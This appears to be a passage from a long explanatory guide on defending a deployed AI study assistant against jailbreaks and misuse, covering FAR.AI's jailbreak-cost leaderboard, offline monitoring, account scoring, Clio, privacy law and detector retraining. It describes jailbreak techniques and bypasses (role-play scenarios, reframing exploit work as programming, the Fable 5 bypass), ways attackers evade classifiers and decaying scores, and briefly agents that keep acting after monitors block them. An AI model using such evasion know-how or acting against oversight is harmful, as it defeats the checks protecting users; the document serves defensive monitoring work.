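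Strict grading probably doesn't explain the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. People also read 100 random responses from each of two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful attacks.

### How FAR.AI estimates the cost of a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 figures are simple averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker, however, may need only one jailbreak, and ten variations on one trick are less useful than ten different ones. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate how much an attacker would spend before finding the first:

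cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

In this model, the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than four. The attacker then tests the survivors on a total of 103 requests, enough to be fairly confident that they work at least 75% of the time.

Suppose each attempt costs $0.02, 5% of candidates pass the first test, and one in 100 is universal. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate, so testing 100 candidates costs about $26. A correction factor of 2 for near-duplicates would raise the estimate to $51.

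The next table gives FAR.AI's estimates for the two models in which it found universal jailbreaks.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The estimates depend on the attacker's method as well as the safeguards. Without the quick first test, finding a chemical jailbreak for Grok would cost $719 instead of $102.

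The choice of measure can also change which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, calls cyber Grok's weakest domain and puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak at $24, but in the table cyber is the most expensive to jailbreak of the four domains where Grok had any universal jailbreaks. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been near-duplicates, or may have only just reached 75%.

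The full results don't support the launch statement's further claim that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every domain tested. An attack only had to work in one domain to count towards the $58 average, and none was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound. FAR.AI uses the 3/n rule, which also applies to false alarms in small samples, to find the highest share of candidates that could still be universal. It then estimates the cost of a search at that share. The bound is the same wherever random search found nothing, including biology for Grok, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any one model's safeguards.

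FAR.AI claims a hundredfold gap by comparing this bound with the simple averages. If modelled costs are used throughout, the two strongest models cost at least 139 times as much to jailbreak as Grok for chemical weapons, but the minimum gap with Gemini in cyber is only about 24 times.

All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They include what the attacker pays to use the model, but not the attacker's time or the risk that the provider closes the account after hundreds of suspicious requests.

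### The Minimal Standard and what it leaves out

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires providers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that attackers can't reliably obtain practical help with weapons or cyberattacks through known or easily discovered jailbreaks of the tested kinds. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard. FAR.AI considers these failures avoidable because other developers already use the necessary defences.

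A deployer could use the standard as a minimum requirement when choosing a hosted model. It would not help in choosing a moderation API or jailbreak layer, since FAR.AI tested neither, and it does not cover everyday concerns like bullying or coursework.

The most important omission is adaptive attacks, meaning any method that repeatedly queries a model and uses the results to improve the attack. Timm and colleagues did allow fixed follow-up messages and a single rewrite by another model that had not seen the target's response. Running a separate search for every attack and request would have cost too much, but they acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the strongest models.

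The leaderboard also leaves out narrower jailbreaks. According to the security company F5, Anthropic considered the bypass that led to Fable 5's shutdown narrow and non-universal. The leaderboard would not record such a bypass, even one that gave an attacker the help they wanted.

FAR.AI also didn't measure whether the answers were accurate. In Anthropic's tests, jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 much worse at difficult science questions, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this effect disappears as models become more capable. Deployers should not rely on attackers getting poor answers.

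FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models appear. The July results already cover older models, and by December 2026 Gray Swan was testing Grok 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.2. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's tracker showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank Grok 4.7 third and Claude Opus 5 fifth. F5 uses a different test, so it is unclear whether Grok's safeguards have improved since July or do better against F5's attacks.

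### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every attack. According to Help Net Security, the proof shows that for any such set, some prompt gets the AI to disregard it.

The argument builds on the incompleteness theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent, finite set of axioms capable of expressing basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. Adding one of those statements as a new axiom still leaves others that the larger set can neither prove nor disprove.

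Vassilev treats guardrails as the same kind of system. They apply a finite number of rules to an unlimited variety of language, so some harmful prompt will always get through. A deployer can add a rule to block that prompt, but the new set of rules is still finite, so another harmful prompt will get through.

All real guardrails are finite, so that assumption is easy to accept. The result also requires that the AI still answer a wide range of requests, because a single rule that blocked every message would stop every attack but make the product useless. The comparison with formal logic is more questionable, since many detectors estimate probabilities instead of deriving conclusions from axioms. Even without that comparison, there are good practical reasons to expect that some attacks will get through.

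Vassilev's proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how to find it or how long a search would take. Similarly, every combination lock can be opened, but a thief who could try every three-digit combination in an afternoon would never finish trying every 30-digit one. The proof applies equally to Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, yet FAR.AI's search succeeded with little effort against one and found nothing against the other.

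Vassilev's practical goal is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". The attacker's cost per harmful answer also depends on how long each exploit keeps working. A $500 jailbreak that produces 1,000 harmful answers costs the attacker $0.50 per answer, but $50 per answer if the deployer notices and blocks it after ten.

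## Monitoring traffic after the answer is sent

An attack that gets past every live check raises no alarm, so how soon a deployer notices a working exploit depends largely on offline monitoring. Offline monitoring can take hours instead of milliseconds, and it can use models that would cost too much to run on every request. Running GPT-5.2 as a live check on the study assistant would cost about $1,050 a day, while running it offline on a random 1% of requests would cost about $10.

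The drawback is that the user already has the answer. If the deployer discovers on Tuesday that a pupil obtained something dangerous on Monday, it can close the account and warn the school, but it can't take the text back. Actions are just as hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an AI agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working. The service can stop a conversation, but this doesn't undo any action the agent has already completed, so OpenAI tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

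### Patterns that one request does not show

Suppose the jailbreak layer blocks scores above 0.80. One evening a pupil sends 20 messages, and ten of them score between 0.70 and 0.79, so the layer lets them through. If only 0.5% of harmless requests score in that range, ten in one evening would be very unlikely by chance. But one pupil's messages tend to be about the same topic, and an innocent project on poison gas could produce a run of high scores. The pattern is therefore a reason to review the pupil's messages, but not to ban the pupil.

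Slow escalation across separate chats becomes visible when the deployer lines up several weeks of a user's requests in order.

Identical wording can connect accounts that look unrelated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign by operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. They used the results to train Alibaba's models. At its peak, the campaign involved nearly three million exchanges a day across more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. A single request might look like an odd formatting preference, but the pattern is much easier to recognise when thousands of accounts use the same text. On the study assistant, when 30 accounts use the same wording, it is usually because a teacher has set the class a question, so the deployer should look for shared text that has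 nothing to do with homework.

A harmful task can also consist of exchanges that look harmless when read separately. Anthropic found that an app studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps. Over two weeks, at least 25,000 real users chatted with these fake people, believed the service was fully human, and paid to keep chatting. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed the deception or the payments.

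### What to log

The deployer can only find these patterns if it has kept the right records.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Time, and identifiers for the request, conversation and user | Linking messages from one person |
| Every detector's scores, including low ones | Finding near misses and trying new thresholds on old traffic |
| Detector versions and the thresholds in force | Telling a change in users' behaviour from a change in the detector |
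| The decision, and any error or timeout | Finding requests that skipped a check |
| The model that answered | Noticing when a fallback model replaced the usual one |
| Tool calls and their results | Tracing a hidden instruction to its source |
| The text of questions, documents and answers | Human review |
| The reviewer's verdict | Measuring how often the detectors are right |

The user identifier should not reveal who the pupil is. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* recommends hashing the username or email address, which converts it into a fixed string of characters, or using a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in. With an ordinary hash, anyone who has a list of pupils' email addresses can hash them all and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Session IDs let a visitor escape a bad record by starting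 a new session.

Storing all the text may be too expensive or too intrusive, so the deployer could keep the text of every flagged request and a random 1% of the rest. If a pupil splits an essay into three unflagged requests, and the code samples each request separately, the chance of keeping all three is one in a million (0.01³). Sampling 1% of users and keeping everything they send raises that chance to 1%. The first 10,000 requests of the day would be a poor substitute for a random sample, because they would mostly come from people who are active early in the day.

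### An account score that fades

An account score adds up a user's suspicious events and gradually forgets old ones. A simple version is:

new score = old score × 2^(−t/h) + points for the new event

Here t is the number of days since the last event and h is the half-life, the time it takes for the score to halve. Suppose the half-life is seven days, a near miss adds 1 point, a blocked attack adds 3, and a score of 6 sends the account to a reviewer. A pupil who has four events in five days would reach that limit:

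| Day | Event | Old score after decay | Points added | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blocked attack | 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | Near miss | 2.7 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 2 | Near miss | 3.4 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 4 | Blocked attack | 3.6 | 3 | 6.6 |

If the same four events came four weeks apart, the score would never rise above about 3.1.

Patient attackers can exploit the decay. If a pupil triggers one block a week, their score approaches 6 but never reaches it. A second score with a half-life of 60 days would catch this, since it would reach about 21 after ten weekly blocks.

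False alarms can also raise the scores of heavy users who have done nothing wrong. If the detector wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, a pupil who sends 100 messages a day gets a false block about every ten days, and her score would average about 3, halfway to a review. The deployer can correct for this by subtracting the points it expects from false alarms. At a 0.1% rate, an attacker would then have to send 1,000 extra harmless messages to cancel one block. Dividing the score by the number of messages is less safe, because an attacker could halve the score by sending twice as many messages.

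Anthropic has developed a more elaborate score for cyber attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applies it to 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. An account can receive up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, 35 for how much the model and its interface could help, and 30 for actual or potential damage.

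Counting different kinds of suspicious activity would have been a poor way to judge an account's risk, because the number of attack techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score. The attacker with the maximum score of 100, who ran an espionage campaign, used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. This attacker stood out for building a system in which Claude carried out much of the attack without human direction. A deployer whose application can use tools should therefore look at how requests and tool calls fit together, as well as how many flags each account has.

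Guru and colleagues also report that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Since Anthropic had already banned every account in the study, the results don't show how many innocent users would get a high score. Some of the points come from Anthropic's own classifiers, so an attacker who evades them could get too low a score.

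### Estimating what the live checks miss

Attackers rarely report their successes, so the deployer has to estimate how many attacks it missed by having people read a random sample of unflagged traffic.

Suppose the study assistant's check for coursework flags 10,000 of the day's one million requests. Reviewers read some of the flagged requests and find that 80% were flagged correctly, which suggests about 8,000 real attempts to get coursework written. They then read 2,000 random requests from the other 990,000 and find 12 that the check should have flagged, so the share of misses in the sample, p, is 0.6%.

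The Wilson interval gives a range for the true share:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is 0.34% to 1.05%, or about 3,400 to 10,400 missed requests a day, with a central estimate of 5,940. The check's detection rate on real traffic is therefore about 57% (8,000 out of 13,940), with a range of about 44% to 70%. The true range is a little wider because the 8,000 is also an estimate.

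If the reviewers find no misses, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the true share. The rule comes from a short calculation. When a share p of unflagged requests are misses, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no misses in 2,000 requests, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.15%, which would still allow about 1,500 misses a day.

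That is far too imprecise for rare attacks. In the earlier example of 100 attacks a day, the detector missed five, and a sample of 2,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. To show that there were no more than five misses, reviewers would need to read about 600,000 requests without finding any. One reviewer reading 240 requests a day would need 2,500 days to do this. Random sampling works well for measuring common problems like coursework, but the deployer will learn much more about weapons requests from a test with known attacks.

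Reviewers can find more attacks by concentrating on suspicious traffic, but they have to adjust for this when estimating the total. Suppose that in one day, 20,000 unflagged requests scored just below the threshold and 970,000 scored much lower. Reviewers read 1,000 from each group and find ten attacks in the first and none in the second. The best estimate is 1% of 20,000, or 200 missed attacks. Pooling the samples would give 0.5% of 990,000, or 4,950, which is about 25 times too high. By the 3/n rule, the low-scoring group could still contain up to 2,900 missed attacks. Attacks that the detector can't read would end up in that group.

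A language model can label a much larger sample, but its mistakes affect the estimate. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which models such as Flan-T5 labelled too little text as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat labelled too much. Those models are old, but the direction of each model's error was consistent across several datasets. A deployer should have people check some of the model's labels, including some requests it labelled harmless.

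The labels should also record whether the main model refused, since not every missed attack obtains a harmful answer.

### Clio and the search for unknown patterns

Account scores and targeted sampling depend on someone knowing what to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find unanticipated patterns.

Clio first has a language model describe each conversation briefly, for example by stating the task. It converts the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the group with the nearest average. A model then titles and summarises each group, and Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can explore. The system put 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier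 than synthetic ones written to fit a category.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, a million conversations would cost about $490, though the study assistant's million requests would make up far fewer conversations.

In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio, which groups conversations by meaning, caught several of these attempts that simple text matching would have missed.

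They also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. A model gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each group's average score with how often the classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two measures correlated at 0.71. Groups with high concern scores and few flags suggested that the classifiers were missing content they should have flagged. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play with sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged help with CVs, some programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

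This comparison assumes the model's concern scores are correct. If the model and the classifiers both miss the same kind of attack, the group looks safe on both measures.

Clio is also poorly suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic treats Clio's results as leads for investigators and does not automatically ban accounts that appear in a suspicious group.

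### Alerts and human review

Most findings can wait for a daily or weekly report, but some need an immediate alert. A message suggesting that a pupil is in danger should go straight to a trained member of staff. A sudden change in overall traffic also deserves prompt attention, since it could mean that a jailbreak is spreading between pupils.

If the detector flags 0.1% of the study assistant's requests, it raises about 42 flags in an average hour. This count typically varies by six or seven by chance, so 80 flags would be unusual. But traffic depends on the school day, and a lesson on the First World War can raise the count without any attack. Comparing each hour with the same hour in previous weeks removes some of these false alarms. The deployer should also set an alert for sharp drops, which may mean a detector has stopped working.

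The Frontier Model Forum says human reviewers may be harder to exploit than automated checks and better at judging ambiguous cases. Language models can save reviewers time. Kath and colleagues say models can summarise long evidence, draft explanations of decisions and check old decisions for bias against particular groups. Reviewers still need to be able to see the original exchange, because a summary could leave out a sentence that changes the conversation's meaning.

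A provider's alerts don't replace the deployer's own records. OpenAI's misalignment alerts contain only an identifier, which the application uses to retrieve the details. Even when the details show that OpenAI registered a block, the agent may not have stopped. Coverage also depends on how the application calls the model. OpenAI does not apply this monitoring to its Chat Completions API, and for some requests to its newer Responses API, it sends alerts without automatically stopping the conversation.

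### What providers and deployers can each see

A provider sees the traffic under each API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's application, while the deployer sees the application's individual users. Each can therefore find patterns that the other can't.

| Situation | Model provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The same jailbreak appears in many companies' applications | Can compare traffic across API keys | Sees only its own application |
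| One person opens several accounts in an application | Sees unrelated identifiers, or none | Can compare sign-up details and devices |
| A request's meaning depends on the user's age or school | Usually lacks this information | May have it |
| Someone steals an API key | Sees the thief's requests | Sees the cost on its bill, but not the requests in its logs |

Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI API keys from their victims' software vendors and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A deployer can check for stolen keys by comparing the provider's usage figures with its own logs every day. If the provider counts 1.2 million requests and the application recorded one million, something else is using the key.

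Safety identifiers, the user codes described earlier, partly connect the two views. Deployers have to send them consistently, because OpenAI does not carry an identifier over from one of its APIs to another. If the study assistant includes the code with text requests but omits it from image requests, OpenAI can't connect the two types of request. The deployer also has to stop a blocked pupil from opening a new account.

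When OpenAI issues a warning or deactivates an identifier, it can notify the deployer. OpenAI's case record contains the identifier, the type of notice and sometimes a reason, so the deployer can find the user in its own logs.

Intermediaries can prevent a model provider from telling which user sent a request. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, warns in *User tracking* that requests without a user code share one identity when they reach the model provider. One person's policy violation can then get the whole account blocked.

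Neither the provider nor the deployer sees what a user does elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers rarely stick to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Outside information can therefore be essential. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) explains that the company began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says that the company's investigators use leads from partners and public sources alongside their own detection tools.

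### What enforcement achieved in 2026

The cases that providers publish are useful examples, but they don't show how many others the providers missed. When Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards, for instance, it gave no detection rate or average delay for its offline monitoring.

One of Anthropic's cases shows what monitoring can add to live checks. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators then found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

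Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The platform then began sending more permissive models the biology questions that Claude was likely to refuse. The ban still disrupted the service and gave Anthropic information to share with other companies, but the researchers' work continued.

Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In about an hour, one customer drafted an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers didn't block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. A score for the whole account would have been misleading because it would have combined the behaviour of more than a dozen people. The deployer of a school application has a milder version of this problem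 when a whole class shares one login.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though the traffic had been carefully selected. This is a good reason to have people investigate before closing an account.

### Privacy and zero retention

The logs store what pupils tell the study assistant about bullying, illness or problems at home, and almost none of the pupils are trying to jailbreak it.

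For general research, Clio leaves personal details out of its descriptions and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model then removes any summary that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final groups from 5,000 conversations, but they acknowledge that the system offers no formal mathematical guarantee. An attacker might also try to defeat these steps, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

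For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check because it needs to find small groups of attackers and link them to accounts. Instead, it limits the results to a small number of authorised staff. A deployer could similarly restrict access by giving most analysts only scores and pseudonyms, and requiring them to record a reason before opening a conversation.

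Operators can also keep different records for different lengths of time. The study assistant's operator might delete ordinary text after 30 days, keep scores under a pseudonym for a year, and hold evidence from an open investigation until the investigation closes. Deleting the text sooner protects pupils but limits what reviewers can reconstruct. With a seven-day limit, most of the text from a three-week attack would be gone by the time anyone noticed the attack. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, so possible future usefulness is not a sufficient reason to keep it.

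Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. This protects confidential work but removes most of the material for offline monitoring. Anthropic excludes certain zero-retention customers from Clio. The platform in the chikungunya case used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and after the bans its users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero-retention contracts.

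Live classifiers can still work under zero retention, because they don't need to store the text. Some alerts can too, though with less detail. For example, OpenAI's misalignment alerts may give these customers no reason, although a temporary explanation is available in some cases. A zero-retention contract binds the provider but doesn't stop the deployer from keeping its own logs. If the deployer keeps none either, nobody will be able to investigate a missed attack.

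### Monitoring duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires monitoring of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends mainly on what the system is used for. In education, the category includes systems used to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes or detect cheating during tests. It probably excludes a study assistant that only answers questions, but could include one that grades pupils' work.

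Under the Act, the company that builds the study assistant would normally be the "provider" of an AI system, and the school that uses it would be the "deployer". For a high-risk system, both must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law requires otherwise. The company must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it.

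These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Separate rules for companies that supply general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before the rules took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

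The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Its safety chapter calls for monitoring after release and suggests privacy-preserving analysis of logs as one method. It sets deadlines for an initial incident report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Each deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved. With a zero-retention customer, the provider may not learn this until the deployer reports it.

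## Turning missed attacks into new protection

Suppose a reviewer at the study assistant's company finds that a pupil used a role-play scenario to get instructions for making a toxic gas. The jailbreak layer scored the request 0.35, below its threshold of 0.80, and the output checks also let the answer through. The same scenario appears in the logs of 12 other accounts. It will keep working until someone changes the defences.

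### From report to repair

An engineer first tries to reproduce the attack with the same conversation history, model, detector versions and thresholds. Models vary their answers, so a few failed attempts are weak evidence that the attack doesn't work. An attack that works 30% of the time will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

The engineer also needs to find out whether the attack got through because of its scenario or its subject. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a paper on detecting jailbreaks as they change, separates a suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it, then tries the jailbreak with a set of known harmful requests. If the role-play scenario works on 25 of 30 requests, the company needs protection against the scenario. If it works only for the question about gas, the detectors may be weak on chemistry.

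Next, the company rates the attack's severity to decide how quickly to act. Dangerous instructions have already reached pupils, so this attack needs a same-day response. If the scenario had only produced finished essays, the repair could wait for the next detector update.

A temporary rule could go live within hours. It might block any message that contains several distinctive phrases from the scenario. Before switching it on, the engineer runs it on 100,000 stored harmless requests. If it flags none, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the rate of wrong blocks, or 30 a day. The rule will stop pupils who copy the scenario word for word, but probably not those who rewrite it.

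The company retrains its jailbreak detector for broader protection. A language model can write hundreds of variants of the attack for the training data, with different characters, settings and harmful requests. The data also needs harmless role-play, such as an imaginary interview with Napoleon, or the detector may learn to treat all role-play as an attack. The engineer keeps some kinds of variant out of training to test the detector on attacks it has not seen.

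A deployer usually can't retrain a vendor's detector, but can still write rules, add examples to the policy of a guard model that accepts one, and report the missed attack to the vendor.

The retrained detector then goes through regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. The results below are invented.

| Test set | Flagged by old detector | Flagged by retrained detector |
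|---|---|---|
| Unseen variants of the new attack, of 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Older attacks, of 500 | 400 | 385 |
| Harmless requests, of 20,000 | 20 | 22 |
| Harmless role-play, of 500 | 5 | 60 |

The retrained detector catches most of the variants, and the overall false positive rate has hardly changed. But it now flags 12% of harmless role-play, up from 1%, and catches fewer of the older attacks. The engineer should correct the training data and retrain the detector before any pupil is affected.

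Once the results are acceptable, the company releases the detector the same way it would a vendor's update. A trial on live traffic without blocking (shadow mode) can reveal false alarms on kinds of request that the test sets left out. Before the gradual switch begins, the company should decide what would trigger a rollback to the old version, such as an unexplained doubling of the flag rate. The original attack stays in the regression tests, so the company will notice if a later update lets it through again.

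### Cisco's production system

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco runs a cycle like this for business customers and compares it to antivirus software. No known method stops every new attack, so the team focuses on responding quickly.

The first part of the system gathers threat intelligence, which is information about new attacks. Every night it collects the previous day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports, and analysts can add other sources. It then calculates a priority score from 0 to 5:

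P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority of the attack technique, M is the priority of the affected models or applications, S is the credibility of the source, and E is how easy the attack is to implement. E also depends on whether a simple rule could detect the attack and whether training data is available.

Suppose a preprint describes an attack with T = 4, M = 3, S = 2 and E = 5. Its score is (4 + 1.5 + 2 + 2.5) / 3, or about 3.3. If S, the credibility score, were 5, it would score about 4.3. Swanda and colleagues give preprints low credibility because they have not been peer reviewed and are sometimes theoretical. This could delay the response to a real threat, since anyone who reads a preprint can try the attack that day.

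Reports that score above a set threshold go to an analyst. A language model drafts a summary of the attack and suggests ways to detect it. The analyst checks the draft against the original source and looks for false alarms. If existing detectors already cover the attack, there is less to do.

Cisco's quickest form of protection is a signature, a rule that matches patterns in text. Analysts write signatures for YARA, a tool originally designed to identify malware. Signatures work best on attacks that reuse a template. For attacks with more varied wording, Cisco retrains its detection models. Rather than wait for enough real attacks to train on, the company uses a program to generate examples by applying the new attack technique to a collection of harmful requests, including in conversations of several turns.

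The second part, the data platform, stores prompts with their labels, detector scores and signature matches. The prompts come from public datasets, Cisco's attack generator and, where customers allow it, live traffic. The platform also scores prompts with upcoming detector versions, so staff can see what an update would change. People check samples of the automatic labels and prioritise flags and near misses that are risky or unusual.

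Labelling errors limit how accurately Cisco can measure a detector's false positive rate. Suppose a detector should flag no more than 0.1% of harmless requests, but 0.5% of the requests labelled harmless are really attacks. A perfect detector would flag those attacks and appear to have a false positive rate of 0.5%, five times the limit.

The third part handles releases. Cisco never changes a deployed version of its guardrails. It installs each new version beside the old one, which makes rollback easy. A new signature goes through three stages:

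1. The platform runs it on all stored prompts, and staff inspect what changed.
2. The full set of guardrails scores a large collection of prompts in a test environment. The other detectors have not changed, so the platform can reuse their stored scores.
3. Customers receive the signature gradually, sometimes after a shadow trial.

Model updates take longer because retraining can change decisions about requests unrelated to the new attack. The threat intelligence team and the model's owners compare the old and new versions, correct systematic mistakes and run the new version in shadow mode. When they can't see customers' prompts, they look for changed decisions on synthetic or previously collected prompts.

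This caution has precedents in antivirus software. Swanda and colleagues cite a 2012 case in which Sophos's antivirus program mistook its own updater for malware. The program quarantined the updater's files and so could not download new signatures.

Swanda and colleagues say that customer use has validated the system, but they report no detection rate, false positive rate or time from discovering an attack to releasing a signature. The only speed they give is "several days to weeks" for model updates. The paper therefore describes the process usefully but gives little evidence of how well it works. A small deployer could still copy the system's separate versions, shadow trials and quick rollback without employing a team of analysts.

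### Learning from a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much protection a system can gain from a handful of example jailbreaks. They tested six kinds of jailbreak, including encoded requests and gradual escalation over several turns. For each kind, a language model imitated the examples to produce 1,000 similar attacks with different harmful requests. The researchers used these attacks and some harmless requests to update the defences in five ways.

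| Method | What changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A language model writes rules that match the attacks | Strong on the same variant, much weaker on altered ones |
| Fine-tuning | The input guard model gets further training | Best on both, with the smallest rise in refusals |
| Embeddings | A small classifier learns from embeddings of the prompts | Much weaker on altered variants |
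| Examples in the prompt | The guard model sees the five most similar attacks | Lost less on altered variants than text patterns did |
| Defensive suffix | The system adds protective text to each user's message | Sometimes did better on altered variants |

After one example of each kind of attack, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate by a relative average of 99.6% on the same variants and 93.6% on altered ones. If half the attacks in each group had worked before the update, 0.2% of the same variants and 3.2% of the altered ones would still work, so an attacker who altered the technique would be 16 times as likely to succeed.

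Generating more attacks from each example helped a great deal. Using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly overall, although it improved fine-tuning substantially.

The low rate of refusals for harmless requests is less certain. These requests came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations with inappropriate content already removed. Pupils' questions about war or drugs could cause more false alarms. Peng and colleagues also trained the guard on requests from the same collection they used for testing, and acknowledge that this may explain part of the good result.

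The altered attacks were a fixed set, so the study doesn't show what would happen if an attacker kept probing the retrained guard. The study also assumes that the deployer can recognise successful jailbreaks after the model has answered. If monitoring misses them, the deployer has no examples to learn from.

Newer systems automate more of the cycle. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small guard model that went through six rounds of updates in production. The system looks for new jailbreak techniques and kinds of harm that the guard doesn't cover, and each confirmed failure starts a round of training. The current guard helps filter the new training examples, which focuses each round on requests near the guard's decision boundary.

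*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) converts observed attacks into safety rules and stores them in an external memory that guides later answers, leaving the main model unchanged. *GuardrailAgent* similarly updates its store of attacks using prompts found online and techniques described in research papers, and reports an F1 score of 95.8%.

*DARWIN* (2026) continually trains a guard against an attacking system that also evolves. Its guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks, more than any other guard it was compared with. However, that figure is hard to interpret without a false positive rate.

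Automatic updates also let attackers influence the detector. If pupils repeatedly put phrases from a known jailbreak into algebra questions, a system with no human review might learn to block algebra. The deployer should have someone check a sample of new training examples before each update.

### The Claude Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the method presented a security exercise as ordinary programming work.

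On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model the next day, ending a 19-day suspension.

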